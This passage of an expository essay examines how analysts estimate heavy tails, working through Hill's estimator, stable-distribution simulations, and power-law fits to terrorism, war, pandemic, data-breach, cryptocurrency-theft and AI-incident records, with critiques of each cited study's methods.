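The analyst's method of estimating α matters. Economists often plot the logarithm of each loss's rank against the logarithm of its size and fit a straight line by least squares. *Zipf Law and the Firm Size Distribution* (Bottazzi, Pirino and Tamagni, 2013) compares several versions of this regression with Hill's estimator in small simulated samples. It finds the regressions unreliable and recommends Hill's estimator whenever the analyst has the individual observations. Even the best regression, which subtracts one half from each rank to reduce bias, has about twice the variance of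 Hill's estimator.

Their survey of earlier work includes a study by Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier, who applied both methods to the market values of the 500 largest listed firms in the United States for each year from 1978 to 2004. Hill's estimator averaged 1.09 and the corrected regression 0.87, so the first implies a finite mean and the second an infinite one. A gap this large would be unusual with 500 exact Pareto observations. It suggests that the firms' market values do not follow the exact Pareto distribution that all the favourable simulations assume.

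### When the fitted family is wrong

Weron's *Levy-stable distributions revisited* shows how misleading an estimated exponent can be when this condition fails. Lévy-stable distributions are the possible limits of suitably rescaled sums of many independent terms. Their exponent α lies between 0 and 2. At α = 2 the distribution is normal, and below 2 it has a power-law tail and infinite variance. Weron drew symmetric samples of 10,000, a million and 100 million values, then estimated α from the samples alone.

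| True α | Hill estimate from 10,000 values |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| 1.8 | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| 1.95 | 4.4 to 4.6 |

In the last two rows, the estimates imply a finite variance, although the true variance is infinite. Economists had rejected stable distributions for share prices because the estimated exponents were near 3. Weron argues that a stable distribution with α of about 1.8 would produce the same estimate, but adds that this doesn't show that prices follow such a distribution.

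The errors arise because the power law begins only far out in the tail. A stable distribution with α close to 2 looks nearly normal in the middle, then falls steeply, and settles into its true exponent only at very high levels. For α = 1.8, Weron got close to the right answer only when he set the threshold so high that fewer than 50 of the 10,000 values exceeded it. Analysts usually choose the number of exceedances by looking for a range where the estimate levels off, and here it levelled off at about 2.85, between 200 and 400 exceedances. With a million values he could recover 1.8, but only from the top 0.04% of them. For α = 1.95, no threshold gave the right exponent even with a million values.

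The theorems on convergence rates do not show this. The stable distributions with α = 1.5, 1.8 and 1.95 all have b = 1, so the error shrinks at the same rate for each, and only the constants differ. At a level that a small fraction p of values exceed, the tail departs from an exact power law by a relative amount of about 8p at α = 1.5, 41p at α = 1.8 and 220p at α = 1.95. Keeping the departure below 10% therefore leaves about 120 usable values in a sample of 10,000 at α = 1.5, 24 at α = 1.8 and 5 at α = 1.95.

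The mistake also affects extrapolation. Suppose she sets the threshold at the 300th largest value of the α = 1.8 sample and asks how likely a value above it is to exceed 100 times the threshold. The fitted exponent of 2.85 gives 1 in 500,000, while the true chance is roughly 1 in 10,000.

A small sample may not show whether the tail follows a power law at all. In *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, Heyde and Kou (2004) concluded that the usual methods for telling power-law tails from exponential ones need particularly large samples. According to *Testing for tail behavior using extreme spacings* (2010), Heyde and Kou put the requirement at tens of thousands of observations and sometimes hundreds of thousands. The main reason is that an exponential tail can lie above a power-law tail over much of the range that a sample covers. In the insurer's case, 1 in 7 losses will pass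 $5 million under the exponential tail from the previous section, compared with 1 in 11 under the Pareto, and the Pareto tail is the higher of the two only above about $7 million.

But the requirement is much smaller for very fat tails. *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011) reports simulations of eight tests whose null hypothesis is an exponential tail. The table gives the chance that a test rejects this hypothesis given 500 observations from a Student's t distribution.

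| Tail exponent of the Student's t | Chance of rejecting an exponential tail |
|---|---|
| 1 | practically 100% |
| 2 | 97% to 100% |
| 3 | 55% to 78% |
| 4 | 23% to 48% |
| 5 | 17% to 58% |

So 500 observations are plenty when α is 2 or less, and the difficulty is greatest when α is around 4 or 5. Heyde and Kou's warning is therefore most relevant to financial returns, whose exponents are often in the difficult range. For harms with exponents like those of wildfires or earthquakes, a few hundred losses could rule out an exponential tail. Better tests may help further, since *Testing for tail behavior using extreme spacings* finds that its tests become much more powerful when the analyst first divides the data into blocks.

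Even after the exponential is ruled out, the lognormal remains possible. Taleb thinks the long debate over whether wealth is Pareto or lognormal has little practical significance, because κ approaches 1 for a high-variance lognormal, as it does for a very fat power law. He may be right about how quickly an average settles, but the two families still give very different probabilities for a billion-dollar loss.

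### Why some simulations come out well

Salazar's samples of 100 give better estimates of α than some of Weron's samples of 10,000. Salazar drew every value from a Pareto tail, where the power law holds, but at α = 1.8 fewer than 50 of Weron's 10,000 values were in the range where it holds. An analyst who knew this and used only the top 50 would get a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.3, which is wide but includes the true value. If she instead trusted the level stretch of the plot and used 300, her interval would be about 2.5 to 3.2, which excludes it. The second interval is narrower because the usual standard error assumes that all the values used follow the power law, and so it shrinks as she adds values even when they don't.

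Weron's results for α = 1 and α = 1.5 show that the assumed distribution family doesn't have to be exactly right. Stable distributions aren't Pareto, but with these exponents they start to follow a power law at values low enough that a sample of 10,000 includes many points from the tail.

The poor results for averages and top shares have a different cause, since they occur even in exact Pareto samples. Both quantities depend on losses larger than any in the sample. The plug-in method does better because it fills in those losses from the Pareto formula, which is correct by construction in a simulation but might not be for real losses. The previous section considered two bends at $100 million. If the exponent changed to 2.5 there, the insurer's true mean would be $2.9 million and the plug-in estimate would still be about right. If it changed to 0.5, the mean would be infinite.

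She can test part of the assumption by raising the threshold and checking whether the estimate of α changes. But if α is 1.5, only about five of her forty losses would exceed $4 million, and an exponent estimated from five losses has a standard error of about 45%. To check whether the tail follows the same power law from $1 million to $1 billion, she would need many losses throughout that range.

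## Records of wars, terrorist attacks and pandemics

Researchers know the true tail of a distribution only in simulations. For deaths from terrorism, war or disease, they can only fit several models to the one historical record and see how much the estimates differ. Even estimates that agree may all be wrong.

### The chance of an attack like 9/11

The RAND-MIPT terrorism database records 2,749 deaths in New York from the attacks of 11 September 2001. The next deadliest entry, a 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether 9/11 was a statistical outlier or an event that smaller attacks gave reason to expect. They removed 9/11 from the database's 13,274 deadly attacks for 1968–2007 and used the rest to estimate how likely at least one attack of that size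 had been.

A simple version of their calculation starts with the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people, for which α is about 1.4. (Papers on conflict usually report the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher, so theirs is 2.4.) The chance that such an attack kills 2,749 or more is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or 1 in 2,600. The chance that at least one of 994 attacks does so is 32%.

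This treats the threshold and the exponent as known. To allow for errors in both, Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap, which draws new records from the existing one:

1. Draw as many attacks as the record holds, at random and with replacement, so that some attacks appear several times and others not at all.
2. Choose the threshold at which a fitted power law lies closest to the drawn attacks, and estimate α from the attacks above it.
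3. Use the fitted tail to compute the chance that at least one attack reaches 2,749 deaths.

They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results. The best threshold was nine or ten deaths in 48% of the redrawn records and four or five in another 15%. In that 15%, α averaged only 1.2, and these fatter tails raised the overall estimate. They then repeated the exercise with the threshold fixed at ten deaths, using the power law and two distributions with thinner tails.

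| Tail model | Threshold | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | estimated | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Power law | 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Stretched exponential | 10 deaths | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Lognormal | 10 deaths | 11% | 6% to 17% |

Most of the range from 11% to 35% comes from the choice of model. With the threshold fixed, replacing the lognormal with the power law adds 19 percentage points. Letting the threshold vary adds five more, but it has a larger effect on the interval, raising the upper end from 41% to 67%.

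Likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how probable the data are under two models, could not distinguish the power law from either alternative model using the attack data. The choice of model hardly matters for Clauset and Woodard's question, because they would have called 9/11 a statistical outlier only if its probability had been below about 1%. It matters more to an insurer pricing the risk, because each attack is three times as likely to be as large as 9/11 under the power law as under the lognormal.

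Changing the database changed the estimate about as much as changing the model did. The Global Terrorism Database has 38,255 deadly attacks for 1970–2007, and the power-law estimate from it is 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. This database defines terrorism more broadly than RAND-MIPT, so it includes a 1994 massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda that RAND-MIPT leaves out. *Discussion* (2014), a published comment on the paper, objects that even some of RAND-MIPT's entries are really war crimes. It also questions whether deaths are the right measure of severity for terrorism, since the purpose of terrorism is to frighten. It compares two attacks in May 2013, one of which killed 449 times as many people as the other but was far less well known in Western countries.

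Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another such attack in 2012–2021, for three assumptions about how often terrorists would strike.

| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The number of attacks matters more here than the tail, and it was also harder to foresee. It rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. One decade would also do little to settle which tail is right. At 2,000 attacks a year, the chance of ten years without a 9/11-sized attack is 54% under the power law and 81% under the lognormal, so such a decade would favour the lognormal by only 1.5 to 1.

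### A higher threshold, a different answer

Reich and Porter (2013) fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the same attacks, also excluding 9/11, in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. The shape parameter ξ is again 1/α, or zero for an exponential tail.

| Threshold | Attacks above it | ξ (90% interval) | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack |
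|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 853 | 0.56 (0.48 to 0.63) | 9% |
| 50 deaths | 102 | 0.34 (0.15 to 0.50) | 1% |
| 100 deaths | 33 | −0.03 (−0.45 to 0.25) | practically zero |

The tail looks fat with a threshold of ten deaths and exponential with a threshold of a hundred. In a pure Pareto tail, the scale σ equals ξ times the threshold, which would be 5.6 at ten deaths. The estimated σ is 9.5, and the bootstrap interval for the difference excludes zero. The tail therefore seems to bend downward from a power law, although Clauset and Woodard's goodness-of-fit test did not reject one.

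Reich and Porter prefer the higher thresholds because extreme events may have different causes from ordinary ones. In the southern United States, for example, tropical storms produce most of the extreme rainfall, and an analyst can't learn much about them from thunderstorms. Reich and Porter doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to 9/11. In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard reply that a flexible model fitted to few observations can overfit, and that statisticians have no settled way to compare models fitted above different thresholds. They also give some priority to the power law because it was the only distribution with published explanations of how terrorism could produce it.

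The power law's estimates change much less with the threshold, as Reich and Porter acknowledge. But a power law with one free parameter is always a straight line on a log-log plot, so its stability isn't evidence that the tail is straight. The estimate of practically zero has a worse problem, because an attack of this size happened. Anyone who accepts the fit above 100 deaths has to conclude that 9/11 came from a process that the other attacks don't represent. In that case, the other attacks can't be used to estimate the probability of the next one like it.

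A planner has no reason to leave out 9/11, the largest attack on record, although doing so makes sense when testing whether it was an outlier. Adding it back to the 994 attacks would lower the power-law α only from 1.40 to 1.39. It would have far more effect on a fit to only 33 attacks in which the distribution's shape can vary.

The intervals in these tables may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested Clauset and Woodard's bootstrap on simulated records of 1,000 attacks each, using three distributions with the threshold either given or estimated. In four of the six combinations, the 90% intervals for the chance of a 9/11-sized attack contained the true value about 90% of the time. In the other two, they did so only 64% and 71% of the time. The 71% came from the generalized Pareto distribution with an estimated threshold, where the estimates tended to put the threshold too low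 and make the tail too fat.

### War deaths and the size of humanity

Wars have much fatter tails than terrorist attacks. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, compiled 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed at least 3,000 people. The list includes civil wars and some mass killings by dictatorships. For the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimate ξ at 1.50 (standard error 0.12), so α is about 0.67. When they restate each death toll as the same share of today's population, α falls to 0.63. Both values of α imply an infinite mean.

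To allow for the ceiling on deaths, Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale. With L as the lower threshold and H as the world population, then 7.2 billion, they replace each death toll y with

z = L − H·ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

The formula barely changes a toll far below the ceiling and sends the ceiling itself to infinity. It turns 73 million deaths, their figure for the Second World War, into 73.4 million, but 7.1 billion into 31 billion. The stretched values have no upper limit, so an unbounded fat tail is a legitimate model for them. Cirillo and Taleb fit a generalized Pareto distribution to z and convert it back into deaths, which gives a finite mean for wars above L:

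mean = L + (H − L)·e^c·c^α·Γ(1 − α, c), where c = ασ/H

and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function. They call this the shadow mean, because much of it comes from wars larger than any in the record.

For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the shadow mean is 36.9 million and the sample mean is 17.7 million, a ratio of 2.1. Across other thresholds the ratio ranges from 1.85 to 2.88. The highest ratio, at a threshold of 50,000 deaths, is doubtful because lowering the threshold that far adds many smaller wars and should reduce the shadow mean, but the published shadow mean hardly changes.

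The exact ceiling, H, makes little difference. Raising it to 9 billion increases the shadow mean to 40.4 million. The exponent, ξ, matters more. Moving it two standard errors in either direction, with the scale fixed, gives estimates of about 15 million and 55 million, the lower of which is below the sample mean. The correction is in the right direction for a tail this fat, but its size is only roughly known.

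The reliability of α depends on the historical records used to estimate it. Cirillo and Taleb give 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China and say the true number could be a tenth of that. Part of the fall in the tax census may reflect a loss of surveyors and tax collectors rather than deaths. Historians also group separate campaigns under one name, such as the Mongol invasions, which creates very large events that nobody at the time experienced as a single war.

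To test for such errors, Cirillo and Taleb drew each toll at random between the lowest and highest published estimates, which hardly changed ξ. They also removed up to 10% of the conflicts at random, 100,000 times, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of cases. Random removal isn't quite the right test, though, because historians are more likely to have missed small ancient wars than large ones. Cirillo and Taleb's reply that nobody would have overlooked a war with a million or two dead doesn't cover wars just above 25,000 deaths, where their tail starts. Missing those wars would make the recorded tail look too fat. The conflicts since 1500 offer some reassurance, with an α of 0.71.

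A narrower and more uniform record gives an even lower exponent. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and a later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset studied the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War data, counting only deaths in battle. For the 51 wars above 7,061 deaths, α is 0.53. He left out civil wars because they have different causes and fewer very large cases, which is also an objection to Cirillo and Taleb's mixture.

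### Pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb applied the same method to disease in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*. Their record has 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The median death toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. They estimate ξ at 1.62 from only 25 epidemics, those above their threshold of 200,000 deaths, so α is about 0.62. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, which gives a 95% interval for α from about 0.4 to 1.7. Unlike the war record, this one is too short to rule out a finite mean, even ignoring the ceiling.

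They report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, about one and a half times the sample mean of 13.9 million. But their parameter estimates seem to imply a much larger correction. With ξ at 1.62 and the fitted scale of 1.17 million, the formula gives a shadow mean of about 57 million. It gives 20 million only with the smaller scale that describes all 72 epidemics together, which have a sample mean of 4.9 million. In both cases the shadow mean is about four times the sample mean.

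Some of the death tolls are as uncertain as those of ancient wars. Cirillo and Taleb changed every toll at random by up to 20% and still found ξ above 1, but 20% is a small error for an ancient plague. The record also combines pandemics from different eras. The Antonine plague of 165–180 killed about 7.5 million people, or 3.7% of humanity, which corresponds to 283 million today. Whether a similar disease would now kill a similar share depends on medicine, travel and the density of cities, and can't be determined from ξ.

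Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputes that paper's choice of tail distribution. He finds that a lognormal fits all 72 epidemics well, while a power law fits only those above about 33,000 deaths, with a tail exponent α of 0.34. The two curves are close over the observed range, but the power law gives higher probabilities for the most extreme epidemics. He estimates that roughly 1 in 60 recorded epidemics would kill more than a billion people under the power law, compared with 1 in 400 under the lognormal.

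Corral may well be right that the data do not establish a power law, but even under the lognormal, the average of past epidemics would be a poor guide to the expected toll. The lognormal's spread is so wide that, with deaths capped at the world population, its mean is about 14 million, nearly three times the sample mean.

### Where the fits disagree

| Record | Analysis | Threshold (deaths) | Fitted tail |
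|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | Clauset and Woodard | 10 | α = 1.4, lognormal also plausible |
| Terrorist attacks | Reich and Porter | 100 | close to exponential |
| Conflicts since AD 1 | Cirillo and Taleb | 25,000 | α = 0.67 |
| Interstate wars | Clauset | 7,061 | α = 0.53 |
| Epidemics | *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* | 200,000 | α = 0.62 |
| Epidemics | Corral | 33,000 | α = 0.34 |
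| Epidemics | Corral | 1,000 | lognormal |

Terrorism is the only case where a thinner tail removes the danger. Apart from 9/11, the attacks above Clauset and Woodard's threshold killed between 10 and about 500 people, a factor of 50, and the estimated danger depends on the shape of the tail just beyond that range. The interstate wars above Clauset's threshold span a factor of more than 2,000 in deaths, and the largest killed tens of millions of people, so we know without a model that wars can be catastrophic.

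Even for wars, the power law is fitted to data that don't include the very worst outcomes. The present world population is about 110 times the death toll of the Second World War. Under an untransformed power law with α at 0.67, 1 in 23 wars deadlier than the Second World War would kill everybody. No recorded war provides a test of that figure, so readers should be wary when writers use war exponents to argue about extinction from AI.

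### Has war declined since 1945?

All these fits assume that the process producing the deaths has stayed the same. Many scholars think it has changed for war. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run, and others have called the scarcity of large wars since 1945 "the long peace". If they are right, exponents and frequencies estimated from older wars would overstate the present risk.

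Part of the disagreement is over how to compare the sizes of wars. Pinker uses deaths relative to world population. Scaled to the population of 2015, the An Lushan rebellion's 13 million deaths become 389 million, while the Second World War's 73 million become 228 million. Cirillo and Taleb object that this inflates old wars and so makes war appear to have declined. Clauset adds that using this measure means assuming violence is proportional to world population, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. A per-person rate is still the right measure of an individual's chance of dying in war, but it is a poor test of whether the causes of war have changed.

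Cirillo and Taleb also find that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths have started on average 93 years apart, so the sixty years they cite without one are unremarkable. If such conflicts start at a constant rate, the chance of a gap at least that long is about 52%. When deaths are measured relative to population, the average gap is 35 years and the chance is 18%. They also find that large conflicts since 1500 are consistent with a constant rate. At one point they conclude that the data favour neither a change nor the absence of one, which seems right. But they later say that humanity has been "as violent as usual", and a failure to detect a trend doesn't support that claim.

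Clauset used simulations to test whether the long peace could have arisen by chance. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, and a quarter of the 95 wars on record met that threshold. Nineteen large wars began in 1823–1939 and only five in 1940–2003. He kept the starting date of every war, drew its size at random from the whole record, and repeated this many times. In 62% of the simulated histories, some stretch of at least 64 years had five or fewer large wars, even though the chance that a given war would be large stayed the same throughout.

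That percentage counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. A stricter calculation fixes the dates in advance and counts only the last 64 of the 181 years. If large wars occurred at a constant rate, five or fewer of the 24 would fall in that period about 10% of the time. This is weak evidence of a decline, and weaker still because people chose the starting date after seeing the Second World War end.

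Clauset then extended the simulation to find how long the peace would have to last before 95% of the simulated histories contained more large wars than the real one. If large wars continued at the post-war rate of one every 12.8 years, it would take about another 100 years. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. In an interview with Nautilus, *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he put the wait at 100 to 140 years and said that a model that included where wars happened, who fought and why might shorten it.

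Clauset concludes only that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic, not that efforts to prevent war have failed. He accepts that there is substantial evidence that mechanisms such as alliances, trade and democracy promote peace. Someone convinced by that evidence can reasonably expect fewer large wars, but can't yet confirm this from the number and size of wars alone. If nothing has changed, Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

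### Counting catastrophes directly

An analyst can avoid fitting a tail by counting how often disasters of a given size have occurred. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a post on the blog Bounded Regret, combines lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. It finds 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about 0.02 a year. It estimates a rate of 0.002 a year for events that kill 10%, or a 5% chance in the next 25 years.

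The first rate comes from a count. The second is 0.002 a year, at which one would expect a single such event since 1500, so it depends on an assumption about the tail. The post assumes that frequency falls in inverse proportion to the share killed, which is a power law with α equal to 1. If α were 0.63, as for Cirillo and Taleb's rescaled wars, the rate would be more than twice as high. The assumption fails below 1%, since it predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity and the recorded rate is 0.08.

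The post also finds apparent jumps in the number of catastrophes in the 1500s and the 1900s, and attributes them mainly to better reporting. Starting the count in 1500 reduces this problem but leaves only five centuries of data. Famines have become rarer since then, probably because of better food production and storage, so even a complete count would not give today's rate.

Despite these faults, the records cover decades of terrorist attacks and centuries of wars and epidemics. Researchers could also measure every event in deaths, which put events from AD 165 and 1945 on the same scale. Anyone estimating the tail of AI harms has only a short record, from systems that developers replace within months, and often has no count of deaths or other common measure of severity.

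## Records of data breaches, software losses and AI incidents

Among computer failures, data breaches have the record most like those of wars and epidemics. The number of people whose details are exposed is a natural measure of a breach's size, so analysts can compare a breach at a hospital with one at a credit-card company.

### Stolen personal records

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 data breaches between 2000 and November 2008, mainly in the United States. The largest, at the retailer TJX, probably exposed more than 90 million identities. Above about 70,000 identities, the survival function of breach size follows a power law with exponent α = 0.7 ± 0.1. This exponent is close to those for wars and epidemics, and it implies an infinite mean if one ignores the upper limit on breach size.

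Maillart and Sornette checked the power-law fit against the stretched exponential, which has one more parameter and includes the power law as a limiting case. The extra parameter significantly improved the fit only below 70,000 identities, so the power law fails there. They think the record is missing most small breaches, because infected home computers alone should have produced a huge number of them.

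When the exponent α is below 1, the total number of identities stolen typically grows faster than the length of the record, even if breaches occur at a constant rate. The total after time t grows as t^(1/α), or about t^1.4 here, so doubling the length of the record multiplies it by about 2.7. This happens because a longer record has more time to include a giant breach, but someone who watched only the total would conclude that security was getting worse.

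Maillart and Sornette also suggest that the exponent comes from the distribution of organisation sizes. The number of organisations with more than S employees falls roughly as 1/S (Zipf's law). In their data the largest losses grow with the number of employees as S^1.3, so only organisations above a size proportional to V^(1/1.3) can lose V identities. The share of organisations that large falls as V^(−0.77), and 0.77 is within the error of the fitted 0.7. The two exponents match only if a breached organisation is almost as likely to lose a large part of its data as a small part.

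Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, reached a different answer using another American list, compiled by the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. They fitted more than twenty distributions to 2,253 breaches of known size from 2005 to 2015. They checked each fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the fitted distribution were correct. Only the lognormal passed, with a p-value of 0.21. The others, including the power law, all had p-values below 0.05.

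Much of this disagreement comes from the range of breach sizes being fitted. Edwards and colleagues fitted breaches of every size, and Maillart and Sornette had already found that a power law doesn't fit the smaller ones. If smaller breaches are underreported, as Maillart and Sornette believe, that underreporting is part of the reason the lognormal fits well.

The test is also insensitive to the tail. With 2,253 breaches, it rejects a distribution at the 5% level only if the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions exceeds about 2.9 percentage points. A curve that matches the smallest 98% of breaches can't be more than 2 points off among the largest 2%, so the test won't reject it whatever shape it has there. Edwards and colleagues note that the largest breaches deviate from their fitted line.

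Their forecasts show how fat this lognormal's tail is. For the year after September 2015, they gave a 75.6% chance of a breach of at least 5 million records and a 53.6% chance of one of at least 10 million. If large breaches occur independently, these probabilities imply about 1.4 and 0.77 such breaches a year. They also gave a 25.7% chance of a breach of 80 million records within three years, or about 0.1 a year. The forecast frequency therefore falls by a factor of 7.8 between 10 million and 80 million records, close to the factor of 8 that a power law with α = 1 would give.

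Over that range, the choice between the two tails makes a modest difference. If breach frequency fell as a power law above 10 million records, with Maillart and Sornette's exponent of 0.7, the three-year chance of an 80-million-record breach would be 42% instead of 26%. The gap is wider for larger breaches. A breach of a billion records would occur about once in 33 years under the power law, but roughly once in 200 years if the lognormal tail keeps getting steeper as the three forecasts imply.

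Breach sizes did not grow over time in either study. Maillart and Sornette found that the number of breaches rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, while the proportions of large and small ones stayed the same. Edwards and colleagues found no growth in size or frequency over the ten years they studied. Their yearly average seemed to rise after 2013, but the monthly and quarterly averages show no obvious rise, and the largest breach in their data, of 130 million card numbers, dates from 2009.

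Converting a count of breached records into a financial loss requires a cost model. Edwards and colleagues applied two published cost models to their forecasts and obtained a total cost of between $4 billion and $179 billion over three years. That 45-fold range is far wider than the gap between the power law and the lognormal over the observed data.

### Thefts of cryptocurrency

Losses from blockchain thefts can be measured in dollars. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 to study when operators should have the power to freeze funds. They fitted a power law to the 601 technical exploits in which a freeze might have helped. These exploits cost $9.6 billion in total, and fewer than 50 of them account for about 80% of that total.

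Elem and Talmon fit a power law with an exponent of about 1.33 to 601 losses. On the figures they report, their Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is evidence against the power law, although they say it confirms it. The gap between the data and the fitted distribution is 0.150, with a p-value below 0.001, and a small p-value counts against the fit. With 601 losses, a gap of 0.08 would be enough for a p-value of 0.001. The losses are certainly concentrated, even if they don't follow this power law.

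Elem and Talmon also do not say whether their exponent of 1.33 describes the survival function or the probability density. If it describes the density, α is only 0.33, and the largest exploit would account on average for at least two-thirds of total losses, or more than $6 billion. The major exploits they describe cost around $600 million each, so an α of 1.33 is more plausible. However, if the power law with that α covered all 601 exploits, the top 50 should account for only about 54% of losses, compared with the observed 80%. A higher threshold would bring the two figures closer, but Elem and Talmon do not state a threshold or compare the power law with another distribution.

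Their exclusions matter more for tail estimation than their test does. They excluded ten "systemic failures", including the collapses of the Terra/Luna currency and the exchange FTX, because no emergency freeze could have prevented the losses. This makes sense for their question, but those ten events accounted for $61.8 billion, or 78% of all the losses in their record. An insurer who used the exponent from the remaining exploits to price cryptocurrency failures in general would be ignoring most of the recorded losses.

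### Ratings in place of losses

The best-known public record of AI harms is the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection that relies largely on media reports. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds classifications and severity ratings to it. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which contains 1,498 incidents involving AI, algorithmic or automated systems.

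The tracker assigns 567 of these incidents to malicious actors, 314 to failures and limitations of AI systems, 243 to discrimination and toxicity, and the rest to four smaller groups. Each incident has thirty ratings from 0 to 5, three for each of ten kinds of harm. The three ratings cover direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the rater inferred from the description. The kinds of harm include physical injury, financial loss, environmental damage, malicious content and violations of privacy or civil rights.

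These ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unspecified amount. Hill's formula needs the ratio of each loss to the threshold, which ordinal ratings don't provide. Any estimate of α therefore depends on an assumption about how far apart the levels are, and the ratings fit the two assumptions below equally well. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the tracker's 1,498 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. Suppose the other 322 all have ratings from 2 to 4, so that 1 in 33 of the incidents rated 2 or higher reaches level 5. If each level starts at twice the loss of the level below, level 5 starts at eight times level 2, α is about 1.7 and the average loss is finite. If each level starts at ten times the loss of the level below, α is about 0.5 and the average loss is infinite.

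The top rating is also open-ended. Losses of $1 billion and $1 trillion could both be rated 5, so the scale is least informative for the incidents that matter most to a tail estimate. The export does have fields for numbers of people, which could support an estimate for some kinds of harm if curators filled them in consistently.

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, cite earlier work which found that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the severity of the same incident differently because their information is incomplete. They argue that ranking harms is safer than assigning precise numbers that nobody can justify. Ranking is reasonable for deciding which harms to examine first, but it doesn't record how much worse one harm is than another, which is needed to extrapolate to extreme losses.

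Giudici and colleagues summarise the ratings with two kinds of index. The first, from Vei and colleagues, treats each kind of harm separately and is higher when more incidents have high ratings. The second combines direct, indirect and inferred harm and measures how unevenly the incidents are spread across levels 1 to 5. The table gives both for five of the ten harms.

| Harm | First index, direct harm | Rank | Second index | Rank |
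|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1 | 0.359 | 10 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 4 | 0.391 | 6 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 7 | 0.438 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 9 | 0.459 | 2 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 10 | 0.461 | 1 |

The rankings are nearly reversed because counts are most unequal when almost every incident has the same rating. Under the paper's formula, the second index reaches its maximum of 0.462 when all incidents have the same level, whether that level is 1 or 5. Environmental harm is within 0.001 of this maximum because nearly all incidents have the lowest rating for it.

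Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index value doesn't by itself indicate greater severity or prevalence, but suggest it can help identify harms that deserve closer examination. That advice is hard to follow when a harm ranks first on the index because it is almost always negligible. Neither index measures how much of the total harm comes from the few largest events.

### Incidents per unit of use

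A count of incidents can still help estimate frequency if the analyst knows how much people use the systems. Road-safety agencies, for example, divide deaths by miles driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents with contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies, attempts something similar for frontier AI. It compares two indices for 2023 to 2025, each an average of several series that start at 1 in 2023.

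The incident index has four parts:

- Incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database.
- Lawsuits about such systems, of which they count 173 over the three years.
- A combined series from OpenAI, covering notices and moderation under European law and reports to an American child-protection centre.
- A combined series from Anthropic, covering banned accounts and reports to the same centre.

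The usage index averages the number of Gemini users, the number of ChatGPT users, the number of daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process (in tokens), and company spending on access to models. Company spending has double weight to balance the other four measures, which mostly reflect consumers.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues then recalculated the ratio with one or two series removed, and it still fell in 44 of 45 combinations. In the exception, which left out both the lawsuits and the AI Incident Database, the incident index rose to 146. They attribute this to missing company data for 2023. They are probably right, but this also means that the finding relies on the two series that depend most on journalists and lawyers.

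Leaving out series one at a time can't detect an error that the remaining series share. If AI was exactly as harmful per use in 2025 as in 2023, true incidents would have grown by a factor of 19.3. Recorded incidents grew by a factor of only 3.8, so the share of incidents recorded would have fallen to about a fifth of its earlier level, for example from 5% to 1%. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the extra media attention AI now gets. A newspaper that reported a chatbot's false answer in 2023 has little reason to report similar answers once they are common.

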